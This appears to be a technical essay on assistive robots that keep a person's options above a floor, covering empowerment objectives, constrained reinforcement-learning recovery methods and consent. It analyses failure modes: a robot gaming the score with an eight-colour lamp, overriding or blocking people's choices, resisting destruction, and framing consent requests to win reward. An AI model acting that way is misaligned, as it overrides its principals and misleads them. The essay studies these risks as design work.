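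Someone with a cold may want to stay in bed and have the dishes done. The robot does no housework and stands ready to escort them, because the option of going out is worth 3 bits even if they don't use it. The result could be worse with effective empowerment, which depends on how the person behaves. A person who sleeps all day does the same thing whatever happens, so their actions have no mutual information with later states, and the robot could raise the score by waking them.

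Putting options first also discourages commitments, because a decision that can't be undone uses up options. Suppose ESCORT gives the person eight outcomes in each round, and one of them is a permanent move to a sister's house, where they would have 1 bit. If the robot quietly blocks the move, they have seven outcomes, or 2.81 bits, in every round. If it allows the move and they take it with probability m per round, the share of discounted time they spend at home is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9m) with γ = 0.9, and their average is 1 bit plus twice that share. This average falls below 2.81 bits once m exceeds about 1.2%, so a robot that puts options first blocks the move for anyone more likely than that to choose it.

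A floor that applies in every state already rules out some commitments, including this one, but it lets the person use up any options they have above it. Under strict priority, once the person is below the floor, losing even a fraction of a bit counts against a commitment, so the robot has a reason to resist even a small one.

The person may also want help that reduces their control. Du and colleagues imagine a robot helping someone through a hallway full of heavy objects. It can clear a path, which keeps the person active, or carry them, which makes them passive. They note that either may be right depending on the context, but a robot that maximises the person's own control will favour clearing the path even for someone who is exhausted. A goal-based score is less one-sided because it gives the robot credit for being willing to carry them.

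The robot can also raise the score without helping the person. It could install a lamp with eight colours and hand over the remote control, which adds 3 bits because the person can freely choose among eight outcomes. CHORES with the lamp then gives 4 bits and meets the floor, so the robot can go back to earning 10 points while the flat stays cluttered and the lift stays broken. Clipping gives the robot more reason to do this, because it is free to pursue the task once it reaches the floor. The designer can prevent this by leaving lamps out of the score, but has to think of them in advance.

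### Experiments with option-maximising assistants

Published experiments on assistants that increase a person's options are more encouraging than these examples. None of the experiments described here puts options strictly first, so they are better evidence about the aim of increasing options than about ranking that aim above everything else.

Du and colleagues built a grid world in which blocks trap a simulated person, and an assistant can move the blocks without knowing where the person wants to go. Each setting had 100 trials with random goals. With the person in the centre and a block on each side, the assistant that maximised empowerment succeeded every time and took 4.8 steps on average. An assistant that tried to infer the goal from two candidate squares, one of them correct, also always succeeded, in 2.57 steps. Its success rate fell to 50% when every square was a candidate and to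 55% when there were two candidates and both were wrong. It sometimes put a block on the true goal, and the person waited beside it forever. Preserving options was therefore slower than inferring the goal from a short list that included it, but more reliable when the list was wrong or covered every square.

In the user study, 20 participants tried to land a simulated spacecraft with an assistant that could change their controls. Each person played 50 rounds with an assistant trained only on landing and 50 with one whose training added a bonus for the diversity of positions the craft could reach. The success rate was 33% with the bonus and 17% without it, a significant difference. Participants also rated parts of the task as easier with the bonus. They reported more control over the craft, 4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale, but this difference was not significant after correction for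 multiple comparisons.

With simulated pilots, Du and colleagues tried weights for the bonus from 0.00001 to 10 and got the best results with a small one, 0.001. When the weight was too high, the assistant tended to override the pilot and hover, and in some cases it prevented landing. Landing gives up options, because a landed craft can no longer reach many positions. This is the closest experimental support for the objection, because strict priority amounts to an infinite weight. However, the assistant measured the variance of sampled positions rather than empowerment itself, so a better measure might have given different results.

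How well the assistant estimates the person's options matters a lot. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* tested assistants in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated partner that imitated human players. In a cramped kitchen, the team scored 91 with the paper's contrastive estimate of empowerment, 69 with an assistant that acted at random and 5 with the estimate of Du and colleagues. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the scores were 8.4, 6.0 and 5.7. An assistant that prioritizes a poor estimate can therefore do more harm than one that acts at random. The paper doesn't test the method with real people.

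It also proves a link between empowerment and what the person wants. For a long enough horizon,

√E ≤ (β/e) J,

where E is effective empowerment, J is the person's average reward and β is again the person's reliability. More empowerment therefore guarantees a higher minimum reward on average. The proof assumes that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states, and that every state can be reached in the long run. Someone who mainly wants to rest doesn't fit the even spread, and an irreversible decision puts some states permanently out of reach. The guarantee therefore says little about the cases behind the objection. The paper itself warns that a couple with a child has fewer places to go on holiday, and that an assistant should not stop people from having children.

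The most favourable result with real users comes from *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, in which 78% of participants preferred a coding assistant trained with a method called Empower (p = 0.015). The assistant learns to complete text that a language model can easily predict and to stop once the continuation becomes too uncertain. Unlike a robot that insists on escorting someone, it leaves the next real decision to the programmer. It also doesn't maximise an option score directly.

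*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* reports a double-blind study in which 18 participants used two assistants, Empower and an untuned model whose suggestions were capped at 20 tokens (short pieces of text). Each participant worked on a Python problem for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each assistant. Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the other model's, and deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted from Empower. They found Empower's suggestions more relevant in 61% of cases, but this result was not statistically significant (p = 0.240).

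The p-values match one-sided tests on 14 and 11 people out of 18, and two-sided tests would double them to about 0.03 and 0.48. Empower also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333, and they were about half as long. An assistant that made fewer and shorter suggestions, but wasn't designed around empowerment, might have won some of the same votes. The result does suggest that people like an assistant that leaves decisions to them, at least in competitive programming, but nobody in the study had lost options or wanted to give any up.

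### Predictions from theory

Heitzig and Potham predict how an assistant would behave if it softly maximised their long-term score. They report no experiments. Some predictions follow from proofs about small models, and others are informal.

One proved result is that the assistant asks for confirmation when it expects mistakes. In the model, a person orders A or B and gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and each step of delay discounts the outcome by 1%. The formula in the proof gives a discounted chance of 89% that the person gets what they meant if the assistant obeys at once, and 96% if it asks for one confirmation. A second confirmation lowers the figure slightly, so the assistant asks once and then obeys. An assistant that maximises ordinary empowerment has no reason to ask, because that score doesn't account for mistakes.

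Heitzig and Potham's argument partly answers the worry about commitments. They argue that a robot has a reason to delay carrying out an irreversible order, since delay keeps the choice open, but will eventually obey, because otherwise the person could never attain the goal behind the order. In the example of the sister's house, however, the robot decides whether to allow the move at all, and losing one goal out of eight lowers the score by only 0.19 bits, so the score's reason to obey is not always strong enough.

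In one model, the robot also makes binding commitments about its own behaviour, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. In another, the robot usually lets the person pause it but prevents them from destroying it, which matters for handing back control.

Heitzig and Potham's informal predictions are less reassuring. The robot might let people hold false beliefs about each other if true beliefs would make cooperation harder. It would give someone the means to harm themselves only if it expected that they very probably wouldn't. And while doing research for people, it could gain more power than they do, because some findings would be useful only to the robot. Heitzig and Potham doubt that all these effects are undesirable, since the robot would cause them only when doing so raised the total score. But a person might still object to being deceived, even if it raised their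 own score.

### Do clipping, soft maximising and tolerances help?

Clipping gains above the floor fixes the robot's behaviour after the lift is repaired, but the objection still applies while the lift is broken. A designer could add a lower threshold, for example by ranking only the first 2 bits above everything else and subtracting 5 points for each bit missing between 2 and 4. The robot then picks CLEAR during the breakdown. If all the task points grew tenfold, the 5-point penalty alone would lead the robot to pick CHORES, but the 2-bit threshold still rules that out. Strict priority would then return only if even 2 bits became unattainable.

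Soft maximising lets the robot sometimes choose lower-scoring actions. Heitzig and Potham's robot takes each action with probability proportional to 2^(β_r Q), where Q is the action's long-term score in bits and β_r sets how hard the robot maximises. If the bits in the lift example stand in for Q and β_r = 1, the robot picks ESCORT 57% of the time, CLEAR 29% and CHORES 14%. At β_r = 3, ESCORT rises to 88%. Soft maximising limits the damage from errors in the score, but it doesn't make the robot more responsive to someone who wants to rest, since the probabilities depend only on bits. A robot that can add the lamp to any action will also still do so 8 times out of 9 at β_r = 1, because the lamp's three extra bits multiply the odds by eight.

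A tolerance helps with a narrower problem by stopping the robot from sacrificing the whole task for a twentieth of a bit. Some tolerance is also necessary because estimated scores almost never tie exactly. If each estimate can be off by 0.1 bit, two actions with equal true scores can appear up to 0.2 bits apart, and a smaller tolerance would let noise determine the choice. But a person who wants the robot to do the dishes instead of standing by may be asking it to give up a full bit or more. A tolerance wide enough to allow that would also let the robot pick CLEAR for someone who badly wants to go out, and only the person can tell the robot which they want.

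The case for strict priority also depends on how long the person's options stay below the floor. If the repair company comes tomorrow, putting options first loses 8 points compared with CLEAR, and few people would mind. If an illness has permanently reduced what someone can do, the robot never does housework again, and the mess might eventually reduce the person's options too. A designer can limit this by having the priority expire after, for example, 14 rounds, so that it loses at most 112 points compared with CLEAR before someone has to decide whether it should continue.

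## How can the assistant bring the person's options back up to the floor?

A robot that puts the person's options first picks ESCORT in every round of the breakdown, because no other action gives the person more bits in that round. But escorting doesn't fix the lift. Suppose the robot gains a fourth action, REPAIR, which takes two rounds and earns no task points. The robot has to cut the power and block the hallway during the repair, so the person has 0 bits in both rounds. From the third round on, the lift works and the person is back to 3, 4 or 5 bits, depending on what the robot does.

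Researchers use "recovery" both for changing a policy during training until it stops breaking a limit, and for acting to get out of a bad situation once the policy is in use. Training can teach the robot to choose ESCORT more often, but no amount of training gets the person above 3 bits if the robot's only actions are ESCORT, CLEAR and CHORES. The robot needs another action, such as REPAIR, which changes the building itself.

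### Recovery steps in training

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), by Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, changes the policy in small steps. Each update looks for the highest estimated task reward among policies that meet the limit and stay close to the current one. "Close" means that the average KL divergence, which measures how much the action probabilities have changed, is at most δ. Approximation errors can still push a policy over the limit, sometimes so far that no policy within reach of the next update meets it. CPO then ignores the task for that update and takes the step

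θ_new = θ − √(2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b)) · H⁻¹b.

θ is the policy's parameters, and b is the gradient of the constrained cost. For an option floor, that cost would be the shortfall. H is the curvature of the KL divergence, so −H⁻¹b is the direction that lowers the cost most for a given change in behaviour. The square root scales the step to reach the edge of the permitted region, and a line search shortens it if necessary.

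To a first approximation, the recovery step lowers the cost by √(2δ bᵀH⁻¹b), so CPO takes it whenever the cost exceeds the limit by more than that. This test covers only one update, so it can't distinguish a floor that is ten updates away from one that no policy can meet. With a broken lift and no REPAIR, CPO would take the recovery step repeatedly, and because the step ignores the task reward, the robot would never learn to fold laundry while escorting. Halving b also leaves the step unchanged, so the steps wouldn't shrink as the policy approached 3 bits, and only the line search could make the policy settle.

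CPO avoids windup because it calculates its multiplier from scratch at every update, so no penalty accumulates during a long breakdown. The experiments didn't involve any person's options. They used simulated robots that ran in circles inside a safe zone or collected apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the constrained quantity close to its limit, while a primal-dual method often corrected too much or too little.

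*Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (Xuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a method meant to recover without giving up the task. If any permitted updates meet the limit without lowering the expected reward, the method takes the one with the lowest constraint cost. Otherwise it takes the update that meets the limit with the smallest loss of reward. Neither rule covers a limit that no permitted update can meet. In that case the optimisation problem as printed would maximise reward, which would send the lift robot back to CHORES, although it is clear from the text that the policy is meant to stay within the limit.

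The method also has a switching margin, an idea from bang-bang control, in which a controller alternates between two fixed settings, like a thermostat. Recovery updates start when the cost exceeds the limit and continue until it falls below a second, lower level, which leaves room for a run of normal updates before the next recovery. For a floor of 4 bits, recovery might start below 4 and end at 4.5. In one simulated task with a cost limit of 5, the cost reached 15 without recovery updates and stayed within the limit with them, though the reward was lower. That comparison doesn't show how much the margin contributed. Xuan and colleagues also report that CPO exceeded its limits in their tests, which they attribute to approximation errors. They have not proved that their own method converges.

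*CSPO* instead scales the correction to the estimated distance from the limit. If the policy exceeds the limit by g and the gradient of the constraint is ∇g, the shortest step back is about g/‖∇g‖ long. For the same excess, the correction is therefore larger where the constraint is flatter. As the lift robot's policy approaches 3 bits, the excess stays near 1 bit while the gradient tends to zero, so the estimated distance grows without bound. This growth could serve as a warning that the floor is out of reach, but a flat stretch on the way to a reachable floor would look the same.

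### Three tiers, and a limit none of them can guarantee

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, extend CPO to limits on probability. The chance that the total cost exceeds a level ℓ must be no more than ε. They replace that chance with an upper bound, known as Cantelli's inequality, that needs only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost. A policy passes if μ ≤ ℓ and

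(1/ε − 1)σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)².

With ε = 2%, the factor on the left is 49, so the mean has to be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. The algorithm, called Canary, has three tiers:

1. If some nearby policy satisfies both conditions, it takes the one with the highest estimated task reward.
2. If nearby policies can satisfy μ ≤ ℓ but not the Cantelli bound, it keeps the mean within ℓ and gets as close to the bound as it can.
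3. If no nearby policy can bring the mean within ℓ, it lowers the mean as far as possible.

On three simulated tasks with ε = 2% and 30 runs each, Canary's average violation rates settled at 0.2%, 1.1% and 1.6%. This caution greatly reduced the reward. With Canary, a walking robot with a limited battery earned a reward of 81, compared with 203 for CPO, which broke the limit 3% of the time, and 1,321 for a robot without limits. Tangri and Calliess chose settings that some policy could satisfy.

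The same condition can be too strict for an option floor, because it would require the person's average score to be seven standard deviations above the 4-bit floor. Even when the lift works, the robot can raise the score at most 1 bit above the floor. If the standard deviation were more than 0.14 bits, the robot could not meet the condition even though it could still reach the floor.

Tangri and Calliess say no tier guarantees that the probability limit will be met. An unreachable floor is an even harder problem, because these methods only search among the policies that the robot's actions and the state of the building allow. If none of those policies meets the floor, the methods can at best reach the highest attainable option score, which is 3 bits without REPAIR.

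Small updates can also miss REPAIR when it is available. Suppose the two rounds of repair have to be consecutive, so a robot that stops after one has to start again. In every round of the breakdown, the robot picks REPAIR with probability p and ESCORT otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted shortfall rises from 10 bits at p = 0 to 12.6 at p = 0.19, then falls to 7.6 at p = 1. An algorithm that reduces the shortfall a little at a time will therefore move a robot that starts below p = 0.19 toward always choosing ESCORT, although always choosing REPAIR would be better. A designer who wants the robot to consider REPAIR has to make it try both rounds in a row.

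### Recovery RL: a second policy for dangerous moments

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, move recovery from the training updates to the robot's actions. They train a task policy that considers only the task and a recovery policy that considers only the risk of breaking a limit. A third component estimates that risk for each state s and action a:

Q(s,a) = c + (1 − c) γ_risk E[Q(s′,a′)].

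Here c is 1 if state s breaks the limit and 0 otherwise, and γ_risk is a separate discount factor for risk. If the task policy proposes an action whose risk is above a threshold ε_risk, the robot takes the recovery policy's action instead.

γ_risk and ε_risk determine how early the robot reacts. In a simulated maze, they were set to 0.5 and 0.15, so a guaranteed collision triggers the switch when it is two steps ahead (a risk of 0.25) but not three (0.125). That is enough warning to avoid a wall, but if each step were a day, even a γ_risk of 0.8 would reduce the risk from a guaranteed loss 90 days away to almost nothing, and the robot would still throw out the folding ramp in March.

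Before the robot starts learning the task, the risk estimate and the recovery policy learn from recorded examples of violations. In a task where the robot had to pull out a block without toppling others, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good results. When the recovery policy overrides an action, the task policy still learns from the outcome as if the action it proposed had caused it. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed the task.

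Thananjeyan and colleagues compared the method with five earlier ones on six simulated tasks, and with fewer methods on a surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles. Its ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method's in simulation, and 3 times as high on the physical robot.

In the block task, the recovery policy was already in control during 95% to 98% of the remaining violations, so the risk estimate had detected the danger but the recovery policy could not prevent it. The share was 83% to 86% in the maze, and 27% to 55% in a version of the block task with a second arm moving through the workspace. On the physical robot it was zero, which means that the risk estimate had missed the danger. The violations counted as failures of the recovery policy may include some where the warning came too late. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that a robot in this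 position could call a human supervisor.

Despite its name, the method prevents violations and does not repair them. A violation ended the training episode, so the experiments never tested whether a robot could recover from one. Once the person is below the floor, c is 1 and the formula gives a risk of 1 whatever the robot does, so it can't distinguish between CHORES, ESCORT and REPAIR. If the robot has to recover from a violation, the designer needs a measure that still distinguishes between actions below the floor, such as the total shortfall. Thananjeyan and colleagues list violations that aren't catastrophic as future work.

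### When is REPAIR worth it?

The total shortfall is the sum of the missing bits over all rounds. REPAIR leaves the person 4 bits short for two rounds, a total of 8. After that, the robot can choose CLEAR and meet the floor. ESCORT leaves the person 1 bit short in each round. REPAIR therefore has the lower total if the lift would otherwise stay broken for more than 8 rounds.

If later rounds count for less, the totals are 4(1 + γ) for REPAIR and 1/(1 − γ) for ESCORT. REPAIR is better when

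4(1 + γ)(1 − γ) < 1, or γ² > 3/4,

so γ has to be above about 0.866. With γ = 0.9, REPAIR costs 7.6 bits and ESCORT 10. With γ = 0.85, REPAIR costs 7.4 and ESCORT 6.7, and the robot leaves the lift broken forever. A designer who picked the discount factor to suit the housework may have made this decision without noticing.

The effect of REPAIR also depends on whether the floor applies to every round or to a discounted average. If it applies to every round, REPAIR can't prevent violations in the first two rounds, but it does end them. If it applies to the average, REPAIR followed by constant ESCORT gives 5γ² bits, which is at least 4 when γ is about 0.894 or more. A floor that was out of reach then becomes feasible, even though the person spends two rounds at 0 bits. To make up for those rounds when γ = 0.9, the robot has to escort the person for 27 rounds after the repair before it can switch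 to CLEAR for good.

Task reward can make the robot choose REPAIR too early. With a penalty of 5 points per missing bit, a robot without REPAIR still nets −2 points per round. With REPAIR, it loses 40 points over two rounds and then nets 8 per round, so REPAIR comes out ahead after 6 rounds instead of 8. The robot accepts the deeper loss sooner because REPAIR also restores its reward from housework.

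### Least shortfall, fastest return or best odds

If nobody else will ever fix the lift and REPAIR always works, a robot that looks far enough ahead will choose REPAIR whether its designer aims for the least total shortfall, the fastest return to the floor or the highest probability of return. These aims can lead to different choices when someone else may fix the lift or when the repair may fail.

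Suppose the repair company is certain to fix the lift after three rounds. The total shortfall is 3 bits if the robot waits with ESCORT and 8 bits if it chooses REPAIR, so a robot that minimises the shortfall waits. A robot that aims for the fastest return to the floor still picks REPAIR to save one round. If it has no repair action, its aim gives it no reason to prefer ESCORT, CLEAR or CHORES during the wait, because all three take equally long. Task reward then breaks the tie in favour of CHORES, which leaves the person with 1 bit. Measures of recovery in training can also leave out how far below the floor a person has fallen. *CSPO* proposes three measures that all leave this out: how quickly a policy returns to the limit, how much reward it keeps and how often it breaks the limit.

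If the company instead comes with probability r in each round, the expected shortfall from waiting is 1/r bits. REPAIR is then better only if r is below 1/8. A discount factor of 0.9 lowers this threshold to about 3.5%, because the deep loss comes immediately and the benefit comes later.

Maximising the probability of return needs a deadline. Suppose the company has a 10% chance of coming each round, while REPAIR works 90% of the time and otherwise damages the lift beyond repair. Without a deadline, the robot should wait, however long it takes, because the company is bound to come eventually. With a deadline of 20 rounds, waiting succeeds 88% of the time, so the robot picks REPAIR, but if the deadline is 22 rounds, waiting succeeds just over 90% of the time, so it waits.

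Total shortfall seems the best default of the three because it accounts for both how deep a loss is and how long it lasts. It can also include the chance of failure. Suppose no company is coming, γ is 0.9, and a failed repair leaves the person at the 3 bits they had before. REPAIR has to succeed at least 70% of the time to beat ESCORT. If a failure would trap the person at 0 bits permanently, REPAIR has to succeed at least 93% of the time.

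### Is a deeper temporary loss acceptable?

A total treats two rounds at 0 bits as equal to eight rounds at 3 bits. For many people the two rounds at 0 bits are worse, because someone with 0 bits can't leave if there is a fire or reach their medication if they feel ill.

If the designer squares each round's shortfall, REPAIR has a total penalty of 32, against 1 per round for ESCORT, so REPAIR is better only if the breakdown would last more than 32 rounds or γ is above 0.968. The designer could also set a second, lower minimum that the robot must never cross. If that minimum is 2 bits, the robot can never choose REPAIR, which protects the person from a short, deeper loss of options but may leave them at 3 bits for the rest of their life.

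Making the loss less harmful is often better than forbidding it. The robot could do the work while the person is away for the weekend, when a blocked hallway doesn't affect them. It could also arrange the work so that the person can stop it at any time and get the hallway back. They would then have at least two outcomes, or 1 bit, and the total shortfall would drop from 8 to at most 6. If the person has to stay at home during the work, it seems right to ask them first, which is part of handing back control.

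Repairs can also take longer than planned. Suppose the repair has a 50% chance of finishing in each round, instead of always taking two rounds. It still takes two rounds on average, but one time in sixteen it is unfinished after four. The expected remaining shortfall is then still 8 bits, the same as at the start, so a robot that compares only expected totals keeps going until the repair is finished. A limit on the number of consecutive rounds at 0 bits would force it to stop, restore access to the hallway and report the problem.

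### How to avoid rapid switching

A robot that switches to recovery whenever the score falls below the floor may switch too often. After the lift is working again, CLEAR gives exactly 4 bits, which meets the floor. But if the robot's estimates are noisy, CLEAR appears to miss the floor about half the time. Each time, the robot escorts the person for a round, sees a score near 5 and goes back to CLEAR. As a result, it escorts the person a third of the time and loses about 2.7 points per round.

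Xuan and colleagues' margin doesn't solve this on its own. In training, costs tend to change gradually, so a margin leads to a run of normal updates. But in the lift example, ESCORT raises the score from 4 to 5 bits at once and passes an exit level of 4.5 after one round. Lowering the entry level helps more. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1 bits and recovery starts at 3.8, false alarms during CLEAR occur in only about 2% of rounds. However, the robot may then overlook real shortfalls of up to 0.2 bits. To avoid that, it can leave the entry level at 4 and aim for 4.2 in normal operation, which means escorting the person a fifth of the time and losing 1.6 points per round.

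The exit level also has to be attainable. If recovery ended only at 5.5 bits, it would never end, because even a repaired lift allows only 5 bits. The designer should therefore check the exit level against both the floor and the highest attainable level.

Switching in the middle of a repair does the most damage. After one round of REPAIR, the person has 0 bits, so a rule based on the current score would switch the robot to ESCORT. If abandoned repairs lose all their progress and the robot keeps alternating between the two, the person averages 1.5 bits and the lift stays broken. A robot that starts a repair should normally finish it unless the person stops it, the repair reaches its time limit, or new information makes continuing worse than stopping.

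### Recovery when resources run out

So far the robot could put off REPAIR without losing the chance to do it. *Distinguish or Homogenize* (Guo and Wang, 2026) studies agents that use up a limited resource as they try to recover. In its opening example, a rescue robot in a mine has 14% of its battery left and doesn't know whether its sensors are picking up methane or smoke. Testing which it is would use about 6% of the battery. Opening the ventilation doors would also use about 6%, and would make the same exit route work in both cases. The robot can't do both and still reach the surface.

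Guo and Wang call these choices distinguishing and homogenizing. The lift robot could face the same choice if it didn't know whether the motor or the door sensor had failed. It could use its battery to find out which one had failed, or to switch the lift to a manual mode that works with either fault.

The margin B*_δ is the smallest starting amount of the resource with which some method can recover correctly with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever fault is present. Below that amount, recovery may still happen, but no method can guarantee that probability for every possible fault. A robot that escorts the person until its battery is nearly empty could therefore turn a temporary loss into a permanent one.

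They also prove a lower bound on the evidence a robot needs to tell two faults apart. With δ = 10%, the robot needs at least 1.76 nats if it never reaches a state where one plan works for both faults. The minimum falls to 0.31 nats if it reaches such a state half the time, and to zero if it does so 80% of the time.

The planner Risk-Budgeted Compatibility Planning keeps a list of the faults that are still plausible. It rejects any plan whose estimated failure probability is above the limit under any of those faults, then picks the remaining plan with the best worst-case chance of success. If no plan passes, it uses a fallback that works for every remaining fault. If no such fallback exists, it takes the plan with the lowest worst-case chance of failure. Of these methods, this one comes closest to aiming for the highest probability of return.

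Guo and Wang tested the planner on simulated computer services with a hidden fault and on a robot with hidden damage in a grid world. They ran both tests with and without sudden losses of resources. Neither test involved a person's options. They disqualified any method that failed more than 10% of the time under the worst fault. The planner stayed within this limit, and in the comparisons they report, it scored 0.007 to 0.351 higher than other planners for success under the worst fault.

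Some competing methods succeeded more often but took too many risks. When losses were sudden, methods that concentrated on diagnosis failed in 25% to 40% of cases under the worst fault. In the grid world, a method that combined success and failure into one weighted score had the highest success score, 0.91, but a failure rate of 32%. This is further evidence against using a single weight to trade task reward against the risk of permanent loss.

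In the most informative test, Guo and Wang replaced the homogenizing actions with others that used the same amount of resources but didn't make one plan work for several faults. The planner's success score fell by 0.12 to 0.34, exactly as much as when they removed the homogenizing actions altogether. Those actions therefore helped by changing the situation, not by giving the planner more actions to search through. When they removed the fallback, the failure rate rose to between 36% and 63%. The tests were small and artificial, and the planner relied on estimates of what each action does, but the results suggest that a robot should reserve enough resources for a fallback before using any on diagnosis.

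### What to do when the loss is permanent

At first, the robot often can't tell whether a loss is permanent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a repair company is coming and a 50% chance that nobody ever will. If the company is coming, it has a 50% chance of arriving each round. Starting REPAIR immediately gives a total shortfall of 8 bits. Waiting two rounds with ESCORT, then starting REPAIR if the lift is still broken, gives the lowest possible average, 6.75 bits. Waiting helps because each round without a repair makes it more likely that nobody is coming. If the robot's ability to repair the lift is running out, it has to start sooner.

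If REPAIR is impossible and nobody else can fix the lift, recovery can achieve nothing more. A robot that stays in recovery mode anyway will escort the person forever, with all the drawbacks of maximising options. But a failed attempt doesn't prove that the loss is permanent, so before leaving recovery mode the robot should check for other ways to reach 4 bits, such as a stairlift or a ground-floor flat. Moving is the person's decision, and the robot can only point out that it would help.

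Once the evidence is strong enough, the robot should stop its recovery attempts and report the best level it can still provide, which is 3 bits here. Someone with the authority can then set a new floor, while the original floor of 4 bits stays on record in case the building gets a new lift years later.

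## When should the assistant hand control back to the person?

Relaxing the floor, putting options first and attempting a repair all leave the decisions with the robot. The robot can also involve the person in three ways. It can ask permission to do something that would let it meet the floor again, such as moving a bookcase. It can ask the person to accept fewer than 4 bits until someone repairs the lift. Or it can hand over the controls, so that the person can steer it or send it away. These options demand very different things of the person, and someone too weak to steer a robot may still have firm views about moving the bookcase. A designer therefore needs separate rules for permission, consent to a lower floor and direct control.

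### Asking permission

Sometimes the robot falls short of the minimum only because it doesn't know what it is allowed to do. Suppose the building has a goods lift at the back, and using it would give the person 4 bits. To get a wheelchair there, the robot has to empty the person's storeroom and then move either a bookcase or a workbench. It doesn't know whether the person would mind. If it treats every unclear case as forbidden, the best it can offer is still 3 bits.

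Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, study robots in this position. They divide the features of the world into free ones, which the robot may change, locked ones, which it must never change, and unknown ones, which it may change only with the person's permission. The robot must also spend at least a set amount of discounted time in goal states, or it could count as safe by standing still. A minimum on the average option score has the same mathematical form if each state and action has a fixed score in bits, so the method applies there too.

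The robot asks about one feature at a time. It stops when it has permission for everything that some adequate policy would change, or when the refusals rule out every such policy. In the second case, it tells the person that it can't reach the goal safely. It chooses its questions as follows:

1. For the possible combinations of answers, find the best policy and note which unknown features it changes. In the example there are two routes, storeroom plus bookcase and storeroom plus workbench. The robot never asks about a feature that no route changes.
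2. Find the smallest groups of refusals that would block every route. The storeroom forms one group by itself, and the bookcase and workbench together form another.
3. Score each feature as p × (share of blocking groups that include it) + (1 − p) × (share of routes that include it), where p is the probability of a yes.
4. Ask about the feature with the highest score. A yes removes every blocking group that includes the feature, and a no removes every route that needs it. Then repeat.

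The robot has found a safe policy if no blocking group remains, and has proved that no safe policy exists if no route remains. Optimisation theorists call the blocking groups irreducible infeasible sets. An engineer can drop a constraint from such a set in a linear program, but the robot needs the person's agreement to drop one.

Suppose the person is 50% likely to say yes to the storeroom and 60% likely to say yes to each piece of furniture. The storeroom scores 0.5 × ½ + 0.5 × 1, or 0.75, and the bookcase and workbench score 0.5 each. The robot asks about the storeroom first and stops if the answer is no. If the answer is yes, it asks about the bookcase, and it asks about the workbench only if the person says no to the bookcase. It asks 1.7 questions on average. A robot that concentrated on the single most promising route would start with the furniture and ask an average of 2.24.

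The scoring rule can choose badly when the odds are lopsided. If the person is 90% likely to say yes about the storeroom but only 10% likely to say yes about each piece of furniture, the robot still starts with the storeroom and asks 2.71 questions on average, although two refusals about the furniture would usually settle the matter. A second rule from Zhang and colleagues estimates how many questions would remain after each answer, accounting for how likely it is that any safe policy exists. With this rule, the robot starts with the furniture and asks 2.09 questions on average.

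The paper's shortcut for finding the blocking groups can miss them because it keeps only groups that share exactly one feature with every route. Suppose three routes each need a different pair of the same three features. Any two refusals would then block every route, but no group shares exactly one feature with each of them. The shortcut returns an empty list, which the algorithm treats as proof that a safe policy exists. Solving for the policy before acting would catch the mistake.

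Zhang and colleagues tested both rules in simulated 6 by 6 grids, where a robot had to reach a switch without knowing which carpets it was allowed to dirty. With 10 to 14 carpets and 200 random layouts per setting, both rules asked nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy, and fewer than simpler rules such as pursuing the most promising route. With 14 carpets, the best possible strategy took about 41 seconds of computing per question, far longer than either rule. A simpler rule that aimed solely at finding a safe policy did well only when most answers were likely to be yes, and one that aimed solely at ruling out every policy did well only when most were likely to be no. The second of the two main rules stayed closest to the optimum throughout.

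The users were simulated too, and their answers were always accurate and independent of each other. A real person might refuse to have the bookcase moved because they have just agreed to empty the storeroom. None of the tests involved an option score.

Once the robot has permission for a route that meets the set minimum, further questions can only help it do its job more efficiently. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, proposes a single interruption for that situation. The robot asks about at most k features and picks them to minimise its worst-case regret, which is how much better another choice of k features could have turned out. A strict limit seems right for questions that mainly help with the housework.

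### Asking the person to accept a lower floor

Unlike permission to move a bookcase, which can restore some of the person's options, consent to a lower minimum only releases the robot from an obligation. The person therefore needs to know what they would be giving up, in everyday terms because few people think in bits. The robot could explain that until Friday it would keep the hallway clear and do most of the housework, but would not come along when they go out.

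The robot also benefits if the person agrees, because a floor of 2 bits would let it switch from ESCORT to CLEAR and earn 8 points per round instead of none. A robot trained to maximise those points has an incentive to phrase the request in whatever way gets the most agreement, so the designer should keep task reward out of the decisions about when and how to ask.

Even a neutral request can put the person under pressure. Someone who can't leave the flat without the robot may worry about what happens if they refuse. The designer can reduce this worry by guaranteeing that ESCORT continues after a refusal and having the robot say so whenever it asks. Asking while the lift still works also helps, because the person then depends on the robot less. But people can misjudge how a breakdown will feel, so consent given in advance should lapse after a set time, and the person should be able to withdraw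 it at any moment.

Asking again after a refusal also puts pressure on the person. If a tired person has a 5% chance of giving in to each daily request, they have a 79% chance of giving in within 30 days. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the robot asks about each feature only once, even if the person refuses. If the person refuses a lower floor, it is reasonable for the assistant to ask again only when something relevant has changed, such as the date of the repair.

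Heitzig and Potham show that how many times a robot should check that a person meant what they said depends on how often the person makes mistakes. At an error rate of 10%, their robot asks for one confirmation. If we apply their formula to an error rate of 30%, the discounted chance that the person gets what they meant is 69% when the robot obeys at once, 82% after one confirmation, 86% after two and 83% after three. At 48%, the best number of confirmations falls back to one, because someone who makes that many mistakes also often fails to confirm a correct order. The model leaves out annoyance, which would lower the best number in each case. Confirmation makes most sense for decisions that are hard to undo, such as accepting a lower floor for six months. It makes less sense for a request to stop, which the person can undo by starting the robot again.

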